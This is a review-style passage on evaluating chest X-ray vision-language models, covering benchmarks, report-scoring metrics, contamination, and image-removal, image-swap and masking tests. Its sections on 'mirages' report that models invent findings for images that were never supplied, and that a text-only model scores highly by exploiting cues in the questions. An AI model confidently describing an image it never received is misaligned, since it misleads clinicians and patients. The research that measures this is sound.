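For *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) needed far more material than a panel could label, so they had GPT-4o rewrite each study's report as bullet points and turn these into multiple-choice questions with four options. This produced about 696,000 questions on 160,000 studies. GPT-4o never received the images, so it could not invent findings from them.

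About 36% of the questions ask whether something is present and 37% ask what is absent. Differential diagnosis accounts for 21%, location for 6% and measurements for 0.4%. In one question, the right answer is mild scarring at the base of the left lung, but three models chose pleural effusion or consolidation.

When a question is written from the report alone, a true option can be marked wrong because it describes something visible that the radiologist didn't mention. Questions about absent findings can have several correct options, since most findings are absent from any one report. In an early sample of 120 questions, reviewers found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer and 3.3% contained invented content. Pal and colleagues then revised the instructions to GPT-4o and added checks. A later study of 300 questions found two errors.

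The automatic checks covered each question's format, medical content and need for radiological knowledge, but not whether it could be answered without the image. A model that received only the text later got the highest score on the benchmark. A model can answer some questions without the image by learning which findings reports usually describe as absent and choosing those.

MedGemma scored 83.2%, the highest of the eight models that Pal and colleagues tested, where random guessing would score 25%. On a sample of 200 cases, it scored 83.8%, compared with 65.7% to 77.3% for three radiology residents. Pal and colleagues describe this as better than expert performance, but residents are still in training, and the test measures agreement with an answer key derived from reports. The residents agreed with each other more than with the models, so some of their answers that were marked wrong may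 be reasonable readings.

### Scoring a written report

Scoring a whole report is harder, because there are many correct ways to write one. The following invented reports show how much depends on the measure:

- **Reference:** There is a small right pneumothorax. The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion.
- **Draft A:** There is no pneumothorax. The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion.
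- **Draft B:** Small right pneumothorax. Normal cardiac silhouette. No pleural effusion.

Draft A misses the pneumothorax, and Draft B is correct. The table gives scores calculated by hand, on the assumption that the software extracts everything correctly.

| Measure | Draft A (misses it) | Draft B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 13 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
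| CheXbert F1 | 0 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 (terms only) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1 |
| RadFact, in both directions | 67% | 100% |

**Word overlap.** BLEU-2 combines the shares of a draft's single words and word pairs that also occur in the reference, and penalizes drafts shorter than the reference. Draft A scores more than twice as high as Draft B because it copies the usual phrasing. BERTScore can partly match "cardiac" with "heart", but it doesn't measure whether a statement is medically correct.

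**CheXbert F1.** CheXbert labels each report for 14 categories, and F1 measures how well a draft's labels match those of the reference report. The labels show that Draft A omits the pneumothorax. Draft B would still score 1 if it put the pneumothorax on the left or called it large, because the labels don't include side or size. In practice, researchers calculate this F1 over a whole test set.

RadGraph F1 compares clinical terms, so Draft B loses points for "cardiac silhouette", which doesn't match "heart size". If Draft B also had "left" instead of "right", its score for terms alone would fall to 0.63, below that of the draft in which the pneumothorax is ruled out.

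**RadCliQ.** This composite includes BERTScore and RadGraph F1, so it can inherit their weaknesses.

GREEN uses a language model to count matching findings and significant errors. Draft A has two matching findings and one significant error, the missed pneumothorax, so it scores 2/3. If both reports contained seven more matching statements about normal structures, the score would rise to 9/10, although the missed pneumothorax would be just as serious.

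**RadFact** uses a language model to split the draft and reference reports into single statements. The model then checks what percentage of the draft's statements the reference supports, and what percentage of the reference's statements the draft supports. The two percentages separate invented findings from missing ones, but every statement has the same weight.

#### Which measure agrees with radiologists?

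Corbière and colleagues developed RadMatch to show which finding caused each penalty. A language model lists the findings in each report and matches those that describe the same thing. Rules and a language model then compare ten attributes, such as side, severity and certainty, and grade each finding from routine to critical. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors, which is one for Draft A and zero for Draft B.

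Researchers test such measures by comparing how the measures and radiologists rank drafts, using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On ReXVal, where six radiologists counted errors in 200 reports, RadMatch scored 0.79, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.81 between the radiologists themselves. The drafts in ReXVal are real reports on other patients. On 624 drafts written by models, RadMatch scored only 0.52, which was still more than twice the score of the best earlier measure.

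Simply asking the same language model for the number of significant errors worked about as well, with 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on the model-written drafts. RadMatch's advantage is that people can check its decisions. When radiologists checked them for 60 CT and X-ray studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it counted, but downgraded 25 of the 100 errors it had rated significant.

### The ReXrank Challenge

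ReXrank is a public leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports. Developers can try their model on public data before submitting it for official scoring on a private test set.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that ran from December 2024 to March 2025 and compared eight new submissions with 16 earlier models. The models wrote only the findings section of each report, which the researchers scored with eight measures. The private test set had 10,000 studies from 67 US sites and came from the same source as the public ReXGradient-160K dataset. The models were also tested on 2,347 studies from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU-Xray and 62 from CheXpert Plus.

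The main ranking used FineRadScore, in which a language model corrects a draft report line by line and rates the severity of each correction. The table gives scores for five of the 24 models on the private test set. FineRadScore and RadCliQ are given as reciprocals, so higher is better for every metric.

| Model | BLEU-2 | RadGraph F1 | 1/RadCliQ | GREEN | 1/FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
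| MedVersa | 0.210 | 0.202 | 1.008 | 0.532 | 0.475 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.963 | 0.531 | 0.475 |
| MoERad-IU | 0.227 | 0.247 | 1.018 | 0.494 | 0.468 |
| CXRMate | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.863 | 0.550 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4V | 0.075 | 0.138 | 0.629 | 0.497 | 0.428 |

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. MoERad-IU ranked first among the 24 models on BLEU-2, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, while CXRMate ranked first on GREEN. GPT-4V, an early general-purpose model, ranked 23rd on BLEU-2 but tenth on GREEN. Its wording differed from the radiologists' more than its findings did.

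#### Normal and abnormal studies

Models did far better on normal studies than on abnormal ones. MedVersa had the best result on abnormal studies, but it wrote a report without significant errors for only 43.3% of them, compared with 89.0% of normal studies. CXRMate-ED followed with 43.1% on abnormal studies and MAIRA-2 with 42.0%. MAIRA-2 had the best result on normal studies, 92.0%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the models' reporting on abnormal cases as less than 45% error-free, but the reports counted as error-free could still contain smaller errors. The share of reports on abnormal studies with no actionable errors at all, a stricter standard, was 11.7% for MedVersa, 13.0% for CXRMate-ED and 10.8% for MAIRA-2. Most models met this standard on 60% to 75% of the normal studies.

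The high scores on normal studies are also less impressive than they look, since a program that always wrote a normal report would do well on them. MoERad-IU avoided significant errors in 90.2% of normal studies and led on most of the measures there, but on abnormal studies it avoided them in only 38.1% and fell to 13th place by FineRadScore. An average over both groups therefore partly reflects the proportion of normal studies in the test set.

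#### Differences between sites

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models separately at 30 of the 67 sites. MAIRA-2 came first at eight of them and rarely fell below sixth place. MedVersa, the overall winner, was first at several sites but 17th, 19th and 20th at three others. CXRMate's rank ranged from first to 21st.

These ranks probably exaggerate the differences in quality. On the whole private test set, the first-place model had a reciprocal FineRadScore of 0.475 and the 20th-place model had 0.446, so a small change in score can move a model many places. The sites also averaged only about 150 studies each. The paper lists Libra among the most robust models in its results but cites it in its discussion as an example of less consistent performance. Still, the ranking shows that the overall winner may not be the best choice for a particular hospital. Readers would need the scores at each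 site to tell how much worse a model performs there.

Some of the radiologists' reports mention changes since an earlier examination, but the challenge did not consistently give models the earlier images. It also did not score a second radiologist's report on the same studies, so the gap between 43.3% and human performance is unknown.

#### The leaderboard since the challenge

All 24 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these percentages don't describe the newest systems. Microsoft reported that UniRG-CXR led ReXrank by a wide margin as of January 22, 2026. Later models may have overtaken it.

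### Comparison with a fixed normal report

A fixed normal report is even harder to beat on IU-Xray, which consists mostly of normal studies, than on MIMIC-CXR. In September 2026, Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to compare the same ten models with such a report on IU-Xray, and none made significantly fewer errors than the report did.

| Report, on IU-Xray | Missed or contradicted findings | Unsupported claims | Significant errors per report |
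|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.369 |
| Fixed normal report | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.381 |
| CheXOne | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.436 |
| Empty report | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.646 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.936 |

MAIRA-2 missed fewer findings than the fixed report, but its additional unsupported claims nearly offset that improvement. Their error totals differed by only 0.012 per report (95% confidence interval −0.031 to 0.053). MedGemma 27B and two other models made a larger number of significant errors than a blank report.

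The result depends as much on IU-Xray as on the models. IU-Xray reports contain only 0.65 significant findings on average, and about half of these are negative statements that answer the doctor's question, such as "no pneumothorax". The fixed report, which is the same for every patient, gets many of these negative statements right. On the 62 studies from CheXpert Plus, where significant findings are more common, the fixed report averaged 2.98 errors, compared with 2.19 for MAIRA-2. Corbière and colleagues recommend publishing a fixed report's score with every benchmark to show how difficult the benchmark is.

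A better score than the fixed report doesn't prove that a draft is useful, because RadMatch counts errors without measuring how long they take to correct. A radiologist may need longer to find and delete an invented nodule than to add a missing one to a standard text.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test images, their reports or something derived from them were part of a model's training data. The model may then repeat what it learned in training instead of interpreting the image. This can easily happen by accident with public chest X-ray collections, because developers pretrain encoders on the same few archives that supply the tests.

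The CXR-LT 2026 organizers removed overlapping patients from their training set and told teams to avoid models that might have been pretrained on the test images. They also allowed only five final submissions per team and gave no feedback on them. These limits matter because anyone who tries enough variants on the same test images will find one that scores well by luck, and teams had made 2,475 submissions with immediate feedback in the development phase. The organizers kept the test labels hidden, but PadChest-GR is publicly available, so the competition still relied on the teams' honesty.

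Private test sets, such as those of ReXrank and the RSNA, offer stronger protection against test data leaking into training, especially for models with undisclosed training data. But a private test set is not necessarily external. UniRG-CXR was trained on the public part of ReXGradient, and ReXrank's private studies come from the same source. Even if the test patients are new, the training data probably included images from the same machines and reports written with the same habits.

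### Saturation and imperfect references

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the achievable maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. That maximum may be well below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that reads every image correctly scores about 95%. A model that has learned the habits of the radiologists who wrote the reports could score higher by reproducing some of their omissions.

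CARE-X's 94.0% on ReXVQA leaves little room for improvement, and further gains could come from better guesses about how reports are written. IU-Xray also leaves little room for improvement on reports. Only 0.37 significant errors remain per report, so a few mistakes in the references or in RadMatch's grading could change the order of the best models.

Comparing a draft with a single report also penalizes correct observations. If a model notes a real rib fracture that the radiologist left out, GREEN, RadFact and RadMatch all count it as unsupported. Training the model to avoid that penalty teaches it to leave out such fractures too. Having several radiologists check the image would correct the reference, but they would still disagree on some findings. Even the specialists who labeled REVEAL-CXR often disagreed about airspace opacity.

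## Testing whether a model uses the image

A model can often answer a question about a radiograph correctly without using the image. If a test includes only images that show the finding named in the question, a program that always answers "yes" scores 100%. Multiple-choice options also give clues, because some diagnoses are much more common than others. A model may also have memorized public test questions from its training data.

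Ordinary training does little to discourage a model from ignoring the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher cross-entropy loss than the best model that uses it, and that the difference equals the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. This difference is small when most answers are the same, as it is for stock phrases in reports. Training sets also rarely pair a question with a blank or wrong image, so a model seldom learns to decline to answer.

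### Taking the image away

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt. The frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time), including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

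GPT-5 wrote a normal report, with findings and an impression, when asked to interpret a chest X-ray that didn't exist. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, and did the same for four other kinds of medical image. For all five kinds, invented diseases outnumbered normal results and refusals. These prompts falsely stated that one image was attached, as an app might after a failed upload. In the companies' own chat interfaces, models more often reported that the image was missing, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

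#### The mirage score

To measure how much of a benchmark score depends on images, Asadi and colleagues divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. They call the result the mirage score. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so its mirage score was 71%.

Without the images, four frontier models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro) kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end. None of the six covers only chest radiographs, and only one, VQA-RAD, consists entirely of radiology images.

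The mirage score exaggerates the problem because it doesn't correct for chance. Suppose a model answers 80% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions correctly with images and guesses at random without them. Its mirage score is 50/80, or 63%, even though it got no useful information from the text. Asadi and colleagues also stress that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from adding images. On balanced yes-or-no questions, any model that makes some errors with images would produce that result by guessing at random without them.

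Comparing the score with chance is more informative. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 37.7% right without images and 66.3% with them, while guessing would get 20%. The researchers then replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without images and rose to 90.9% with them. The original wrong options must have given it clues, perhaps because people who write tests choose alternatives that resemble the right answer. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is what a doctor would want.

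On chest radiograph questions, how much the image improves a model's score depends heavily on the benchmark. Ahmed and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 questions from ReXVQA, where chance is 25%. The models averaged 61% without images and 74% with them. On chest radiograph questions from VQA-RAD, many of which are open-ended, they averaged 31% without images and 67% with them. GPT-5.5 often returned an empty answer, so its scores in these averages come from a small share of the questions.

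### A text-only model on ReXVQA

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to exploit the clues in ReXVQA. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test set, it beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described visual evidence, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The original Qwen model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

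The human scores probably come from the study by Pal and colleagues, whose three readers were radiology residents. The comparison with frontier models is also uneven, because the text-only model was trained on 100,000 similar questions and the frontier models presumably were not. The text-only model's result shows that ReXVQA questions contain enough clues for a high score, but not that the frontier models relied on those clues. A specialist model trained on the same questions could also learn the clues, so its developers should train a text-only model on those questions too and report how much better the model with images does.

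### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need an image by removing the image and telling a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method can miss some of those questions. They tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks, either saying nothing about the missing image or telling the model it was missing and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three when asked to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy was lower with that request in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

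The researchers suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the extra instruction also required the model to give reasons and could have changed the answers in other ways. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images also rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests it had learned something about these tests in training.

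Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that models produce mirages either by answering from patterns in the text alone or by forming a false internal representation of an image and answering from that. If so, removing clues from the questions would help only with answers based on the text. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open-weight models to recognize mirage-like answers, and the best ones were right about 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD. However, they counted an answer as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image, which would also include cases where the model used the image and reached the same conclusion. The two mechanisms therefore remain a hypothesis.

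### Removing the questions that models can guess

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' proposed remedy for existing benchmarks:

1. Every model in the comparison answers all the questions without images.
2. The researchers remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the removed questions, and also remove whatever it can answer.
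4. The models answer the remaining questions with images.

Without the optional step, this filtering removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking in two of them. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options. The method itself can push scores below chance because it keeps only questions that the models got wrong without images. A model that repeats its earlier answers will therefore get all of these questions wrong.

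B-Clean also removes good questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If five models guess at random among four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. When Ahmed and colleagues tested five models without images, the rule flagged 83% of the ReXVQA questions, only slightly more than luck would explain. Adding models to the comparison removes more questions. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

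### Exchanging the image

To test whether a model uses the image it is given, researchers have to change the image and keep the question the same, because removing the image only shows how the model answers without one. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 questions from various medical fields, choosing new images that made one of the originally wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

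*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on chest radiographs. The test covered eight open-weight systems: five vision-language models, two text-only controls that received the question without the image, and a simple classifier, trained on RAD-DINO's frozen features, that received the image without the question.

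The 2,548 yes-or-no questions were about radiographs from MIMIC-CXR:

- 452 asked about a finding that radiologists had marked with a box, so the right answer was always "yes".
- 1,400 asked about a finding from the report-derived labels, with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers.
- 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the image correctly.

#### Two kinds of swap

In a same-label swap, the researchers replaced the radiograph with one from another patient with the same label for the finding in question. If the original showed a pneumothorax, so did the replacement, and the answer should have stayed "yes". In an opposite-label swap, the replacement showed no pneumothorax, and the answer should have changed to "no".

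The researchers then took the questions about findings that a system had answered correctly on the original image and calculated two rates:

- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the percentage of these answers that stayed the same after a same-label swap.
- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the percentage that changed after an opposite-label swap.

They combine the two in the swap specificity premium (SSP):

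$$\text{SSP} = \text{OFR} - (100 - \text{UAR})$$

The RAD-DINO classifier had a UAR of 82.3, so it changed 17.7% of its correct answers when the right answer stayed the same. Its OFR was 59.5, which gives an SSP of 59.5 − 17.7 = 41.8.

A perfect reader would have an SSP of 100. A system that always gives the same answer has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, so its SSP is 0. A system that changes 30% of its answers after either swap, for no good reason, also has an SSP of 0, because 70 + 30 − 100 = 0.

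The table also gives accuracy on all questions and balanced accuracy on the 1,976 that require the image. The RAD-DINO classifier answered only the questions about findings. All figures are percentages except SSP, which is in percentage points.

| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | 72.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
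| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | 65.0 | 61.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | 46.6 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 47.9 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55.3 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
| Always "yes" | – | – | – | 48.0 | 50.0 |

Four systems used the image, but when the label was reversed they kept 41% to 52% of their correct answers, which were then wrong. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it was reversed. Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern for every system on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

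Accuracy alone does not show whether a model uses the image. MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an image, beat two of the vision-language models on the full set of questions. On the 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the vision-language models that used the image, but always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On the 1,400 questions with a mix of answers, it scored 46.4%, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.6%.

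A positive SSP doesn't prove that a system recognized the finding itself. The two replacement images can also differ in tubes, other diseases or the type of view, and a system could use any of these as a shortcut. To check the effect of the view, the researchers repeated the analysis using only questions where all three images had the same view. The four systems that used the image still had an SSP between 16.1 and 33.5.

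### Covering part of the image

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the systems relied on the right part of the image by placing a black rectangle over the area the radiologist had boxed. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers, Gemma-4-26B 29.8%, Qwen3-VL-32B 17.5% and the RAD-DINO classifier 6.3%.

A black rectangle could disturb a model wherever it is placed, so the researchers also covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. This changed 15.3% of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 18.2 percentage points less than covering the marked area did. For the RAD-DINO classifier, the difference was only 3.5 points.

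The RAD-DINO classifier therefore followed the labels best in the swaps but was least affected when the marked area was covered. It may have used shortcuts or real evidence outside the box. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had more than one box, and the rectangle covered only one of them. Two radiologists reviewed a sample of 120 boxes. One judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. An unchanged answer after covering is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on the wrong area.

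The systems' confidence did not indicate whether they had relied on the marked area. Gemma-4-26B's confidence averaged 97.9% in correct answers that changed when the researchers covered that area, and 99.7% in those that didn't. One likely reason for the difference is that answers the model is less sure of change more easily.

### Default answers

Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the radiographs with random noise, a photograph of a cat or no image at all. When given the noise or the cat, the three vision-language models that used the image either answered "no" to questions about findings or gave no answer. Gemma-4-26B declined most of the questions asked with the cat photograph, usually with "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". The RAD-DINO classifier, which cannot decline, answered "yes" to 84.0% of the questions asked with that photograph.

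Qwen3-VL-32B repeated 64.3% of its correct answers without an image, but changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label. A model that can answer correctly without an image may therefore still use the image when it has one.

Accuracy without images also depends on the model's default answer and how often that answer is right. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports that, on its benchmark of CT and MRI questions, MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when it had no image. It was therefore right on nearly all the normal cases and wrong on nearly all the abnormal ones.

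### Comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists answered the same yes-or-no questions for 200 cases, 100 with the finding and 100 without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. When the finding was present, the four systems that used the image answered "yes" about as often as the radiologists did, but they also answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the images without it.

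The radiologists had some advantage because they saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 by 224. They were also co-authors of the study, although they didn't see the systems' answers or the labels while reading. They agreed with each other in 81% of cases, so some of their apparent errors may reflect ambiguous images or wrong labels.

A smaller set of 80 images, all of which showed the finding, gave a very different result. Three radiologists scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 83.8% without seeing the images, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes". Comparing models with radiologists is therefore meaningful only if the test also includes images without the finding.

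Lotfinia and colleagues tested no closed frontier model, partly because their confidence analysis needed token probabilities, so their results don't show how much GPT, Gemini or Claude uses a chest radiograph. The swaps require only a system's answers and a label for each image, so other researchers could run them on closed models. They also asked only yes-or-no questions, and models may use the image differently when they write a report.

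### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline to answer when the image doesn't support the question. They showed each training question four times: with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same general kind and an unrelated image. The model had to answer only when shown the right image. Before this training, when given a blank or wrong image, ten open-weight models answered between 45% and 88% of questions as if the image supported the answer. Afterward, the rate was between 3% and 18%.

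Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest to detect. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training reduced the average rate from 73.9% to 0.4% with blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% with wrong images of the same kind. It also increased the share of valid questions this model declined from 2.6% to 14.8%. Training with blank images alone didn't help with wrong images.

The remaining errors were most common with chest radiographs, where one patient's image can look much like another's. If someone uploads the wrong patient's radiograph and asks "Is there a pneumothorax?", nothing in the question conflicts with the image, so the hospital's software has to check the patient's identity before the image reaches the model.

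## General-purpose models compared with radiologists and specialist models

General-purpose models have improved quickly at interpreting medical images, but in tests from November 2026 they still missed many pneumothoraces. A much smaller model trained for the task found more. Comparisons with radiologists mostly use difficult cases from all of radiology. The best models now come close to radiologists in accuracy on these cases, but score lower when wrong answers lose points.

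### Pneumothorax in late 2026

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested three current general-purpose models on 600 chest radiographs, half of them with a pneumothorax. They tested these models between October 31 and November 26, 2026, and compared them with MedScope-4B-N, a specialist model they had fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters.

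| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% | 84% | 0.460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 97% | 0.377 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37% | 84% | 0.207 |
| MedScope-4B-N | 75% | 91% | 0.660 |

The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a reader that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. At these rates, in a hospital where 50 of 1,000 radiographs show a pneumothorax, Gemini 4 Argon would find 31 of the 50 and raise roughly 150 false alarms. GPT-6 Astra would find about 20 and raise about 30 false alarms, while MedScope-4B-N would find about 37 and raise about 85.

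The comparison favors the specialist model, because its training data included 3,000 radiographs of other patients from the same collection. On 200 patients from another dataset, SIIM-ACR, the specialist model found only 54 of 100 pneumothoraces. Two other versions, trained with different random seeds, found 75 and 70. Gurram and colleagues did not test the general-purpose models on these 200 patients. The labels of the 600 radiographs are based partly on statements by radiologists who read them, but the researchers did not score any human readers on this test.

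A second test used pairs of radiographs from the same patient in ChestX-ray14. One image was labelled with pneumothorax, effusion, nodule or mass, and the other with "no finding". For each model, the researchers calculated how much more often it rejected the finding on the normal image than on the abnormal one. A perfect reader would score 100 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon scored 11, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12, GPT-6 Astra scored 15, and MedScope-4B, an earlier version of the specialist model, scored 17. Wrong labels in ChestX-ray14 probably lowered all four results.

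#### A year earlier

*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in October and November 2025, when newer models were already available. The 10,675 radiographs came from the SIIM-ACR dataset, and 22.3% showed a pneumothorax. All three models had a specificity above 90%, but their sensitivity ranged from 16% to 36%, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax.

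Gemini 2 Pro had the highest accuracy, 79%, but always answering "no pneumothorax" would have scored 78%. Gemini 2 Pro's accuracy and its specificity of 95% imply a sensitivity of about 23%. The researchers suggest that such models could help confirm a pneumothorax, but these figures also imply that roughly four in ten of its positive results were false. That share would be higher in ordinary hospital work, where pneumothorax is less common. For comparison, the researchers cite an external test at several institutions in which specialist networks had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

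The late-2026 models found more pneumothoraces than the 2025 models, but two of the three had lower specificity. The two studies used different images and instructions, so they can't show how much of the change comes from better models.

### Difficult cases: RadLE

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a benchmark of difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It covers all of radiology, and only some cases are chest radiographs. RadLE 2.0 compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. The results had appeared by July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

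According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, nearly matching the radiologists' accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to leave to a human.

The main score adds points for a correct answer according to the model's stated confidence and deducts the same number for a wrong one. "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum of 2,000 for 200 cases would fit a gain or loss of 10 points for each fully confident answer. On that assumption, a model that is always fully confident and gets 120 cases right would score 1,200 − 800 = 400. If it said "I don't know" in half of the 80 cases it gets wrong, it would score 800 without diagnosing any more cases correctly. A model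 can therefore score well below radiologists even if it is nearly as accurate.

#### The first version

The gap was much larger a year earlier. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested five models in August 2025 on 50 cases: 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 radiographs. Each reader had to give the single most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

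| Reader | Tested | All 50 cases | 13 radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists (mean of 4) | – | 83% | 89% |
| Radiology trainees (mean of 4) | – | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | August 12, 2025 | 30% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 5, 2025 | 29% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | August 4, 2025 | 23% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | August 6, 2025 | 12% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 6, 2025 | 1% | 3% |

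In November 2025, the same group tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, 2025). It scored 51% in Google's web interface. Through the programming interface, with the model set to reason at length, it averaged 57% over three runs (59%, 52% and 60%). It was the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees on this test. GPT-5 had scored 30% three months earlier.

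RadLE provides little evidence about routine chest radiographs. Only seven of its 50 cases concerned the heart or chest, and its 13 radiographs showed various parts of the body. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 31% is 14% to 52%. The two radiologists who selected the cases included only diagnoses they had both encountered in the previous five years, which probably helped the human readers.

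### How uncertain labels hide the gap

On ordinary benchmarks, models can appear to match radiologists because the reference labels are uncertain. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, explain this with a simple probability model. If the reference label is the majority vote of several radiologists and a share p of them agree with it, another radiologist with similar training has a probability p of matching it, so that radiologist's expected accuracy is also p.

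Suppose five radiologists check a set of radiographs for cardiomegaly, every heart is close to the limit of normal size, and they split three to two on each one. A sixth radiologist would match the majority about 60% of the time, only ten percentage points more often than a coin toss. If the hearts were clearly normal or clearly enlarged and all five radiologists agreed, the sixth would match them almost every time, while a coin toss would still match them only half the time.

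F1 also depends on m, the share of images with a positive label:

$$E(F_1) = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

If 10% of the images are positive and a radiologist classifies each image correctly with probability p, the radiologist's expected F1 is 0.64 at p = 0.9 but only 0.23 at p = 0.6. Tossing a coin gives 0.17.

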